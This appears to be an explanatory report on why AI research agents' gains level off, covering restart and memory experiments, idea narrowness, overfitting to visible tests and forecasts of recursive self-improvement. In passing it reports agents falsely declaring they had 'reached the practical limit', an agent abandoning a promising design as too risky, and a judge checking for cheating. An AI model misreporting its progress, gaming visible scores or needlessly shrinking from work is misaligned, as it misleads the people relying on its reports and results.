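| PaperBench | Share of replication completed | 36 hours | Individuals to 48 hours | Mostly flat after one hour (o1) | Evaluators re-ran the scripts |
| Speedrun, main contest | Training time | $10,000 | 38 contributors, pooled | Roughly logarithmic, then nearly flat | 40 or more timings per claimed gain |
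| Speedrun, optimiser track | Training steps | 8.7 days | Records without costs | Slowing but still rising | – |
| Autoresearch on nanochat | Bits per byte | Several hundred experiments | None | Flat with a plain loop, higher with other methods | Karpathy's changes also helped a larger model |
| PostTrainBench | Benchmark score | 10 hours | None | Flat after five hours for one model, rising for another | AI judge looked for cheating |
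| AIDE² | Score on hidden data | 99 rewrites | None | Rising in steps | Mostly flat after step 47 on new benchmarks |
| AISI cybersecurity tasks | Tasks solved | 50 million tokens per task | None | Still rising | Pass or fail |
| Erdős conjectures | Conjectures solved | $220,000 in total | None | About one more per doubling | A program checks each proof |

Except for PaperBench, these problems can be tested automatically and with few resources. Where researchers examined the early gains, they found that most came from known techniques, such as better settings, library calls and standard training methods. The curves that were still rising at the largest budget mostly cover many separate tasks or began far behind the best human result. Only the main speedrun contest combines a heavily optimised starting program, an estimate of human costs and repeated timing of every claimed gain. METR ran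 each model only once in that contest.

### Restarting an agent that has stalled

If an agent has already found every improvement its model can find, a fresh copy of the same model starting from the same program should get no further. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment directly relevant to this prediction, in which agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked on a programming-contest puzzle. After 30 attempts each, progress had slowed. For the next 30, some agents kept their whole session and all their earlier programs, while others started with an empty session and only the best program so far.

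| Set-up | Gain with old session | Cost | Gain after fresh start | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | $6.66 | 4.5% | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | $27.51 | 7.0% | $13.97 |
| Four agents sharing programs | 1.4% | $24.67 | 9.2% | $15.32 |

The fresh agents gained about three to seven times as much as the agents that continued, for a little over half the money. With three repeats of each, the differences are only around two standard errors, but they all favor the fresh agents. All the agents used the same model, so the limits of its ability can't explain why the first agents stalled. Long sessions seem to have made them cautious. Over the next ten attempts, the median edit was 6 lines for agents that continued and 40 for those that started afresh.

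Restarts raised the plateau but didn't eliminate it. In a longer experiment with three restarts, the contest score rose by 11.2 per cent after the first, 4.8 per cent after the second and 1.7 per cent after the third. Tan and colleagues think progress slowed because the program was nearing the best possible score, but the gains would shrink in the same way if the agent were running out of improvements it could find. These runs also had budgets of only $20 to $40, so their plateaus may have little in common with the one in the speedrun, which came after thousands of dollars had been spent.

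*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) used budgets of about $60 to $1,000 per run. On one contest puzzle, eight independent runs of the same agent ended with scores between 68 and 100, and the gaps persisted as the runs spent more. This result favours the bumpy landscape over the simplest apple-picking model, in which all long runs end at the same level. To see where the runs had searched, the researchers had a language model judge which programs took similar approaches and drew a map from its answers. Most runs stayed within a small region of the map.

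Their remedy is to branch the run at fixed points. Four copies of the agent take over all the files with an empty chat history, and the run continues from the copy that scores highest. The researchers also tried each half of the remedy alone. These are the average scores over 11 tasks at equal cost, on a scale that runs from the worst result on each task (0) to the best (1):

| Method | Average score |
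|---|---|
| One long run | 0.45 |
| Empty chat history only | 0.55 |
| Branching only | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.71 |

Branching protects a run against an unlucky choice of direction, and an empty history frees the agent from its earlier reasoning. Each helped alone, so unlucky choices and the influence of earlier reasoning probably both hold long runs back. But a fresh start often doesn't take the agent anywhere new. In one run on a packing puzzle, three of the four fresh copies stayed in the same region of the map, and the fourth jumped to a new one. On a cryptography task, single long runs did better on average than the combined method.

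Runs that all end at the same level don't prove limited reach either. Cai and colleagues gave small models logic puzzles of many sizes and found that runs differed most when a model did about half as well as a specialised solver. Runs hardly differed at sizes where the puzzles were trivial or far too hard for the model.

### What an agent should remember

Agents sometimes do better when they keep some memory of past work. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed one part of an agent's memory at a time on machine-learning contests and GPU kernels. Their baseline agent saw only its most recent attempts, about six on average. Another version kept a short summary of every attempt, about 42 on average, and could reopen any attempt in full.

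In the first tenth of a run, both versions set a new best in about 35 per cent of attempts. After that, the rate was 12.0 per cent with the digests and 10.2 per cent without. When the harness merged old attempts into one running summary, the rate was 9.7 per cent, so a summary was no better than losing the old attempts.

These results fit the gains from fresh starts if the harm comes from a long conversation, not a record of past results. Tam and colleagues assembled a new prompt for every attempt, so their agent never built up a long conversation. Cai and colleagues cleared the conversation but kept the files. Tan and colleagues cleared both, so their experiment doesn't show which of the two held the agents back. The record can also be simple, since in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), agents improving prompts did about as well with a note of what worked, what didn't and what to try next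 as with more elaborate notes.

Most of the early slowdown in gains remained when agents had better memory. Across all the models and memory settings that Tam and colleagues tested, kernel speed rose by an average of 65 per cent in the first half of a run and by a further 7 per cent in the second.

### Narrow ideas

An agent may also stall because its ideas resemble one another. If so, running more copies of the agent would mostly repeat the same few ideas. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, looked for such clustering in 219,655 AI-generated research ideas from 155 research areas in 12 fields, including medicine, physics and economics.

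For each idea, an agent received five related papers and had to propose a research question and a method. The study used GPT-5.4 and four smaller open models in five frameworks, ranging from a single prompt to a tournament in which agents rank and refine competing hypotheses. Every prompt included a request for novel ideas, in one case ideas "unlike anything seen before". In four of the frameworks, agents could search for more papers, but only those available when the starting papers came out.

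Tang and Yang turned each idea and each human paper into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two vectors u and v is

1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The breadth of a collection is the average distance over all its pairs.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
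| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The human papers are the starting papers for breadth, and later papers that cite at least one of them for the other measures. An idea has no citations, so its score is the average for the 20 most similar human papers. That average only weakly predicts how often any one paper is cited.

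Mixing models would help little, because ideas from different models were only slightly further apart than ideas from the same model, at 0.570 on average. GPT-5.4 had the narrowest range of the five models. Only 10.5 per cent of the ideas contained a question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4 per cent contained a new method. The AI ideas were more tightly clustered than the human papers in every field except mathematics.

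The gap in breadth is only 7.5 per cent, and the comparison may exaggerate it. Language models write proposals in a similar style, which could bring the vectors closer together. An idea that draws on five papers will also tend to fall between them, nearer the middle of its field. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the study can't link narrowness to a plateau.

Evidence from actual runs suggests that agents also fail to use the ideas they have. On nanochat, choosing better among ideas helped more than generating extra ones. In one of Tan and colleagues' runs, an agent worked out a new design for a kernel but rejected it because of a mistaken cost estimate. It later corrected the estimate but still didn't test the design, because it judged the change too complex and risky. The agent went eleven turns in a row without producing a new program.

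### Gains that don't carry over to new tests

Overfitting can make a flat curve look like it is still rising. An agent that keeps whatever scores highest on one test will keep some changes that help only on that test or that scored well by chance. If this is happening, the score the agent sees should keep rising while its score on hidden tests stalls or falls.

Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, could watch for this because they hid some tests from the agents. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had to improve the training of small language models without changing the models or the amount of training. In one task, they chose 384 worked solutions from a pool of 3,840 to make a model better at mathematics. The other tasks were to choose data for programming, design the reward for reinforcement learning, and set the order of the training problems.

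One agent chose the direction of each experiment, using notes on earlier results, and another wrote the code. A third analysed the outcome without being shown the hypothesis, so that it wouldn't just look for confirmation. On the mathematics task, the agents saw scores on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American school competition. The researchers tested the chosen models on the 2025 problems and three other benchmarks, and the agents never saw those results. A model got credit for a competition problem if at least one of its 32 answers was right.

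| Stage of the mathematics task | 2024 problems (visible) | 2025 problems (hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of training data | 43.3% | 33.3% |
| Agents' choice, at the peak of the hidden score | 47.8% | 46.7% |
| Agents' choice, at the end | 54.4% | 41.1% |

The agents' rows are averages of three runs. Each competition has 30 problems, so the hidden score fell by five problems out of 90 while the visible score rose by six. Chance could account for much of these changes. The final hidden score was still about eight points above the result for randomly chosen data. On all four tasks, the best strategies beat the simple baselines on average over the hidden benchmarks, so overfitting took away only part of the gains.

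More computing power had mixed effects. Tripling both the number of agents directing research and the chips available to them raised visible scores slightly. Hidden scores rose for both kinds of data selection but fell slightly for reward design.

Ding and colleagues also tested agents that developed each strategy without notes from earlier experiments. These agents did worse on both the visible and the hidden mathematics tests, which is further evidence that a record of past results helps. But the full system's figures come from the best of its three runs, which would favour it if the alternatives had fewer runs.

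In the speedrun, re-validation showed no real gains for two older models but confirmed that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had improved before levelling off, so overfitting can't explain their plateau.

### Early stopping, harnesses, ceilings and prior training

Prompting an agent to continue doesn't always prevent early stopping. Tan and colleagues also had agents speed up a kernel for a simulated chip, with a harness that called the agent again after every turn. The agents working alone produced no new program in 532 of 763 completed turns, and those turns accounted for two-thirds of the spending on the model. In nearly all of those 532 turns, the agent ended by declaring a plateau.

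One agent had got down to 1,710 clock cycles when it wrote that it had "reached the practical limit". It later reached 1,644, and a team of agents with fresh starts reached 1,077. An agent's statement that nothing is left to find is therefore poor evidence of a limit.

A harness that is merely wasteful makes gains dearer but leaves the plateau where it is, so METR expects little from a cheaper one in the speedrun. But a harness can also change the plateau's height. Tam and colleagues built one that keeps digests of every attempt and deletes notes the agent has stopped using. They compared it with AIDE and with OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, using the same model and up to 100 attempts per kernel:

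| Harness | Final speed relative to standard code | Gain from attempt 50 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| New harness | 2.99× | 11.9% |
| OpenEvolve | 1.41× | 5.2% |
| AIDE | 1.85× | 0.8% |

An evaluator using only AIDE would have seen a plateau that the same model can pass with the new harness. The new harness's developers made this comparison, so it needs independent confirmation. Li and colleagues are more cautious and conclude that harnesses mainly help agents use their existing abilities more reliably.

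The new harness produced a much flatter curve on machine-learning contests, where a score of 100 marks the gold-medal threshold. It averaged 97.4 after 20 attempts and 98.1 after 100. The model and harness were unchanged, so a likely explanation is that the contests left little room for improvement. The speedrun's record kept falling after the version METR's agents started from, so it had not reached such a ceiling.

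Agents may also have practised on the problem during training. Like remembered records, this would make the gains come sooner and the curve flatten early. METR notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains on the speedrun. If practice is the cause, the same model should improve more gradually on a new, private problem. The restart experiments can't settle this, because they relied heavily on public contest problems and a public kernel exercise.

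### Would one person level off too?

The speedrun's human curve includes fresh starts because it pools 38 contributors, and a newcomer takes over the best program without having experienced the previous contributor's failures. The two contributors METR interviewed set 25 of the 82 records but account for only 12 per cent of the total speed-up.

There is little evidence on individuals, but it shows no early flattening of returns. In PaperBench, people were still ahead of the agent after working on a paper for 48 hours. Of the six speedrun records with reported hours, the first two took about 41 hours of work per 1 per cent gain and the last four took about 11. But those hours come from two of the most successful contributors, who may not be typical.

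A single person might well slow down after using up the ideas they could borrow. METR's AI judge estimated that an original change takes about eight times as much work per 1 per cent gain as a borrowed one. That would slow the person's progress but not stop it.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The best test would use a private problem with a cheap score, a second test that the agents can't see, and a starting program that people have already improved a great deal. Five people would each work on it alone for 100 hours and log their time and computing. Five agents would each spend $10,000, or more if their re-validated scores were still rising. The researchers would then continue each stalled run in six ways, with another $5,000 for each:

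| Continuation | What a renewed gain would suggest |
|---|---|
| Same session, with firmer prompts to continue | The agent had stopped early |
| Same session, with more chips | Too few experiments had held it back |
| Same files, empty session | The long conversation had held it back |
| Best program only, empty session | Old files had misled it, if this beats keeping them |
| Same files, empty session, another model of similar strength | The first model's ideas were too narrow |
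| Same files, empty session, plus a new idea from a person | The agent could use deep ideas but not find them |

If only the person's idea restarted progress, limited reach would be the best explanation. If nothing restarted it and the five people levelled off at the same score, the problem would have a ceiling. The human work would cost $75,000 at $150 an hour, and the agents' work would cost about $200,000. Together, that is slightly more than METR's $250,000 valuation of all the human work on the speedrun.

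METR could run a smaller version now by giving the final programs from its July runs to fresh copies of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If a fresh copy of Claude Opus 4.8 gained another 1.5 per cent for the same money, the first run would have plateaued because of its session or bad luck, and the model could do more than the speedrun results suggest.

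## What the pattern means for forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress depend on how much agents can improve later AI systems. A laboratory could speed up its research by running more agents if they could fully replace researchers. But if each generation of agents soon runs out of improvements it can find, extra copies add little, and further progress depends on people or the next model.

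### Three pictures of AI-driven research

Cunningham and Shetty sort most existing models of AI-driven research into two groups. In one, AI makes human researchers more productive, typically by automating some of their tasks. They put work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) and by Thomas Kwa (2026) in this group.

In the other approach, AI systems can already do a researcher's whole job, and only the cost of computing limits how many a laboratory can run. Better software lowers that cost, so the AI workforce grows. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took this approach in 2025. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* similarly describes the effective workforce of each leading laboratory growing from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

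Both kinds of model imply a lasting acceleration, whereas the apple-picking model implies a one-time jump for each generation of AI agents. The new agents advance quickly and then stall, and the laboratory goes back to human research at the old pace. It stays ahead of where it would have been without the agents, but its lead stops growing.

The invented figures below compare these paths by the total number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles, assuming that human researchers alone double it once a year.

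| Years after agents arrive | Humans alone | AI makes humans 1.5 times as productive | AI replaces humans, and progress speeds up by half each year | One jump of half a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12.2 | 4.5 |

The three AI paths are indistinguishable after one year, but after four years the fastest is almost eight doublings ahead of the slowest, or about 200 times as efficient.

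Cunningham and Shetty point out that neither of the two older approaches fits the present well, because agents already make some improvements without help but can't yet do the whole job. The evidence from single problems favours the one-time jump, but only for agents that work alone. People also use agents as assistants, which could lead to a lasting increase in human productivity.

### Why a series of jumps can look smooth

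If a new model arrived every year and each brought a jump of half a doubling, the yearly totals would be 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6 doublings, exactly the same as if AI made humans 1.5 times as productive. With a new model every two months and smaller jumps, even a monthly chart would look almost smooth.

Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smooth for this reason and two others: human discoveries create new work for agents between releases, and people use the same models as assistants, which adds a steadier gain. Developers also update harnesses all the time.

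The two explanations imply different rates of progress during a period without new models. A laboratory whose researchers are lastingly more productive would keep its faster pace, while one that depends on jumps would soon fall back to the human pace. A laboratory could look for jumps in its own records by counting the validated improvements that agents found each week after a release. If agents have limited reach, most of their improvements on existing problems should come in the first few weeks.

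### When jumps become self-sustaining

Cunningham and Shetty also give a version of their model in which agents improve their own successors. Each period stands for one generation of models. The agents pick every apple up to their reach λ, and people have picked a share h of the apples above it. The total harvest a is then

a = F(λ) + h · [F(1) − F(λ)]

where F(λ) is the share of apples below height λ. The next generation's reach depends on this harvest:

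next λ = k · max{0, a − a_min}

Here a_min is the number of apples people must pick before they can build a useful agent, and k is the extra reach that each further apple gives. (Cunningham and Shetty write k as β, but they also use β for how fast research gets harder.) Once reach exceeds 1, agents can find improvements that no human can.

Without further human work, growth sustains itself if

k · f(λ) > 1

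where f(λ) is the density of apples at the agent's current height. A slightly taller agent reaches some new apples, and those apples make the next agent taller. If the second increase in height is larger than the first, the process speeds up, and if it is smaller, the process dies out. For example, suppose a new agent's reach rises by 10 points. With k · f(λ) at 0.5, the next increases are 5 points, 2.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20. With k · f(λ) at 1.5, they are 15 and 22.5, and they keep growing as long as the apples stay that dense.

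Feedback below the threshold still amplifies outside advances. With feedback of 0.5, any outside advance that extends an agent's reach eventually produces twice the initial gain, because later generations together add as much again.

Human progress makes the condition harder to meet. If people have already picked half of the apples just above the agent's reach, a taller agent finds only half as many new ones, so k · f(λ) has to exceed 2. In general, the harvest equation implies that k · f(λ) has to exceed 1 / (1 − h). Agents are therefore less likely to start a self-sustaining process in a field that people have searched thoroughly, even though that human work may have made the agents possible.

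Cunningham and Shetty describe this version as a proof of concept. They also state the condition in terms of time horizons, saying that growth becomes explosive if each doubling of an agent's time horizon improves its research enough to more than double the next generation's horizon.

Nobody has measured how many improvements are within agents' reach in frontier AI development. Results on small public problems may overstate the number. METR warns that agents may find good solutions to "textbook" or "toy" problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that laboratories use. In the speedrun, agents that started from a recent record improved on it by only 1 to 1.5 per cent, which suggests that few improvements remained within their reach. The next generation of agents could still be able to reach many more.

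### The case for a software intelligence explosion

Eth and Davidson argue that full automation of AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone greatly speeds up AI progress. In their illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Each improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but the next improvement is harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

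Economists measure this balance with r, the returns to research. If research input doubles, software efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. The process speeds up if r is above 1, because doubling the AI workforce then more than doubles efficiency and the same chips can run more than twice as many AI researchers, and it slows down if r is below 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden combine r with three other quantities: the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software, and how steeply returns to parallel labour diminish.

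Ho and Whitfill (2025), writing for Epoch AI, tried to estimate r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. When they measured research input by the number of published papers, their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But the uncertainty was very wide, and they consider the data weak. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision.

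They also made an estimate from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software across the field became about three times as efficient each year. In logarithmic terms, these growth rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. With a weight of 0.67 on computing and the rest on staff, the estimate is

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

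This is close enough to 1 that a small error in any of the figures could change the conclusion.

A shortage of chips matters more, because better software can quickly expand an AI workforce but not the number of chips available for experiments. If research depends on both labour and computing, with a weight of about one third on labour, doubling the workforce on fixed chips raises research output by only 26 per cent. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts r to a third, which puts all of their estimates below 1. If labour can't substitute for chips at all, no value of r is high enough for an explosion.

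Eth and Davidson's argument applies only once AI can do all of a researcher's work, and an agent whose returns level off after a few thousand dollars can't do that. The L-shaped returns of current agents therefore don't refute the argument. They are evidence about when the scenario it describes could begin, not about what would happen afterwards. They are also evidence against forecasts that treat today's agents as extra researchers.

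Ho and Whitfill add that most models of an intelligence explosion are based on the number of AI researchers, although the term usually means that AI systems become smarter. Infinite copies of GPT-2 would probably have achieved little. The apple-picking model separates these effects, since more copies pick the low apples sooner and a smarter AI system reaches higher ones. Nobody has good data on how much more research a smarter system does, so the apple-picking model can't be used to predict how large the next jump will be.

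Economists also disagree about what recursive self-improvement means. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which two METR researchers wrote with seven other economists, presents simple models of how AI could speed up its own development. In a July note (METR, 2026), the two researchers say that different definitions of the term have caused much of the confusion. Feedback too weak to sustain itself would count under a loose definition but not a strict one.

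### Many agents in parallel

In October 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that running huge numbers of agents would not overcome diminishing returns. He accepts that more agents can solve many separate problems faster, but finds that on harder problems the gains from adding agents often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether.

He compares this with some forecasters' assumptions. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, output rises in proportion to the number of researchers. Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast at a given level of software. The table extends these assumptions to larger workforces and adds two of Naam's examples of diminishing returns, in which output grows as the number of agents raised to a power below 1.

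| Assumption | Output with 100 times the agents | Output with 10,000 times the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues: 2.6 times per doubling | 570 times | 330,000 times |
| Eth and Davidson: proportional | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Power of 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| Power of 0.1 | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |

One of Naam's figures from inside a laboratory is close to the bottom row. OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, which corresponds to a power of about 0.1. This isn't a clean measurement of returns, because experiments also need chips, researchers use agents for much else, and later experiments may be larger or better than earlier ones.

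Naam says the clearest evidence on large teams points to logarithmic returns or worse. Logarithmic returns can't sustain runaway growth if each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one needs 20 per cent more research. Each doubling also lets a laboratory run twice as many agents, which raises its research output by a fixed amount, equal to its starting output. The sixth doubling would then take five months. But because the research needed grows by a percentage and output grows by a fixed amount, the research needed eventually grows faster. The 17th doubling would take 13 months, longer than the first.

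Returns that are too weak for runaway growth can still produce a lot of progress. In this example, the first 16 doublings take just under ten years and make the software about 65,000 times as efficient. With a constant workforce, the same doublings would take 87 years.

Naam also discusses OpenAI's announcement that around 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Problems, in an 88-hour run. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. He points out that one can't tell from the size of the team what the additional agents contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the same model on the same problem with, say, 100 and 1,000 agents.

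The best reply to Naam is that his argument mostly concerns copies of one model, while models keep improving. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, made this point in his introduction. Better models could solve problems that no number of older agents could, so steep diminishing returns to copies don't rule out rapid progress. Naam's argument allows for this, though he thinks self-sustaining improvement may require conceptual breakthroughs, and he doubts that parallel agents help much with those.

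AI research consists of many problems, so a laboratory could get nearly proportional returns by giving each agent a different one. Fresh sessions and shared programs can raise a team's returns on a single problem too. Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like and expects to revise his estimates.

*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the website Interconnects, takes a position close to Naam's. It predicts that AI progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because adding computing power and agents also adds loss and repetition. Linear progress could still be fast, and the essay predicts major social disruption within a few years.

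### Time horizons and the cost of reaching them

Many forecasts extrapolate the time horizon, which METR measures on fresh tasks. A forecaster can count twelve runs of an agent with a one-month horizon as a year of research only if the laboratory has twelve fresh problems. If all twelve work on the same program, the later runs may add almost nothing.

Time horizons also leave out cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how much an agent costs for each hour of human work it replaces. He used a METR chart of how several models' time horizons rise with spending. The line for humans is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves all flatten, which means that additional spending extends their time horizons by less and less.

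Ord marks two points on each curve. The sweet spot is where the agent's cost per hour of human work is lowest. Up to that point, a 1 per cent rise in spending lengthens the horizon by more than 1 per cent, and beyond it by less. The saturation point is where it takes 10 per cent more spending to lengthen the horizon by 1 per cent. These are some of the costs he read from the chart:

| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
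|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | Cheapest | $120 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks, its full horizon | $350 |

By these figures, GPT-5 cost about $10 to use on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour one, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, even at their sweet spots. Ord calls this moderate evidence that the hourly cost is rising exponentially. If so, part of the growth in time horizons comes from higher spending, and a model may reach a given horizon well before it is worth using on tasks of that length.

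The evidence has weaknesses. The chart covers only a few models, all now old, and METR appears to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's models. Ord thinks their true costs could be several times lower. Some curves also jump at the end because the model gave no answer until then. Such a model was probably still making progress while its curve looked flat. AISI later found that newer models level off at higher budgets, but this doesn't settle Ord's question, because a longer horizon at a higher budget could still cost more per hour.

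### Why a small budget can hide a large value

An observer might judge how useful agents are by how much laboratories spend on them. Cunningham shows why this can go wrong. Let V = f(E) be the value that a firm gets from spending E on agents. The firm wants the largest possible V − E, so it spends until one more dollar brings in exactly one dollar of value:

f′(E) = 1

The elasticity of value with respect to spending is

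ε = f′(E) · E / V

At the best budget, f′(E) is 1, so

ε = E / V

The ratio of spending to value therefore equals the elasticity. A firm that spends $1 million on agents with an elasticity of 0.1 gets $10 million of value from them. If it also spends $5 million on people with an elasticity of 0.5, it gets another $10 million from the people. Agents then account for a sixth of the spending and half of the value.

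When returns are L-shaped, the best budget also grows much more slowly than the value of the improvements available. Suppose the improvements an agent can find are worth $20,000 in total and, as in the earlier apple-picking example, each $1,000 spent leaves 37 per cent of the remaining value unfound. The best budget is about $3,000, which brings in $19,000. If the same improvements were worth $200,000, the best budget would be only about $5,300, but it would bring in more than ten times as much. A laboratory that trains larger models could therefore gain far more from its agents without spending much more on them.

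The result depends on the firm knowing its returns curve and spending the right amount. Cunningham also assumes that the values of human and agent work can be added together. If agents mainly make people more productive, neither kind of work has a separate value to compare with its cost. The result also describes the total value of a budget, not the value of spending more. At the best budget, the next dollar is worth only a dollar, however valuable the earlier ones were.

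### OpenAI's November 2026 figures

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how a laboratory uses agents. According to its report of 18 November 2026, agents' success rates on research tasks had at least doubled since March, to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours and 35 per cent for longer ones.

Spending rose even faster. The table combines mid-August figures from OpenAI's September report with later figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. All figures are daily costs per researcher, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

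| Researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $2,400 would pay for 16 hours of human work. If OpenAI spends the optimal amount on those agents, they are worth $4,800 a day to it at an elasticity of 0.5, or $24,000 at an elasticity of 0.1. The spending figures fit both elasticities, so we can't tell from them how steeply returns diminish. OpenAI also presumably pays less than list price for its own models, which would make heavy use worthwhile at lower returns.

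Most of the growth in agent use could come from using agents on more tasks rather than spending more on each. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers had run at least four agents at once, and over a tenth had run at least 16. Agent use can therefore rise even if returns on each task are L-shaped.

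The success rates are similarly limited because they are averages over many assignments, and nobody outside OpenAI can see how one agent's result changed as it used more resources. Both the models and the tasks changed between March and October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have started to delegate different tasks, which would explain part of the improvement. Success also varied by type of work, from 69 per cent for communication to 43 per cent for building research infrastructure, so a shift towards easier work could raise the average.

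A survey of 101 research staff gives a rough idea of how much the agents help. The median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff, or 30 per cent of its computing power, for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents. If research output depended only on staff, the first answer would mean that agents make a team about 1.7 times as productive. With Ho and Whitfill's weights for labour and computing, the two answers imply much smaller gains of about 19 and 27 per cent. The question was hypothetical, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

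The report's evidence on ideas is more relevant to whether agents have limited reach. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pre-training researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named and said models had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had supplied key insights. Another had the main idea himself but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

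These accounts are consistent with agents doing most of the shallow work and making few of the deep improvements, though the change in pre-training suggests that the range of work agents can do may be growing. The accounts rely on the memories of a few researchers, who may well forget which suggestions came from the agent. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long, according to Infobae.

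OpenAI also tracks its models with an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. iXBT reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures cover different models and periods, which could explain the small difference. Agent use grew mostly in the last few months of OpenAI's period, so an average over the whole period is not enough to tell whether agents sped up progress.

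OpenAI wants laboratories to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. To show the shape of returns, the published data would need to include how much one fixed model gained on one research problem at several budgets, with failed runs counted and the gains re-validated.
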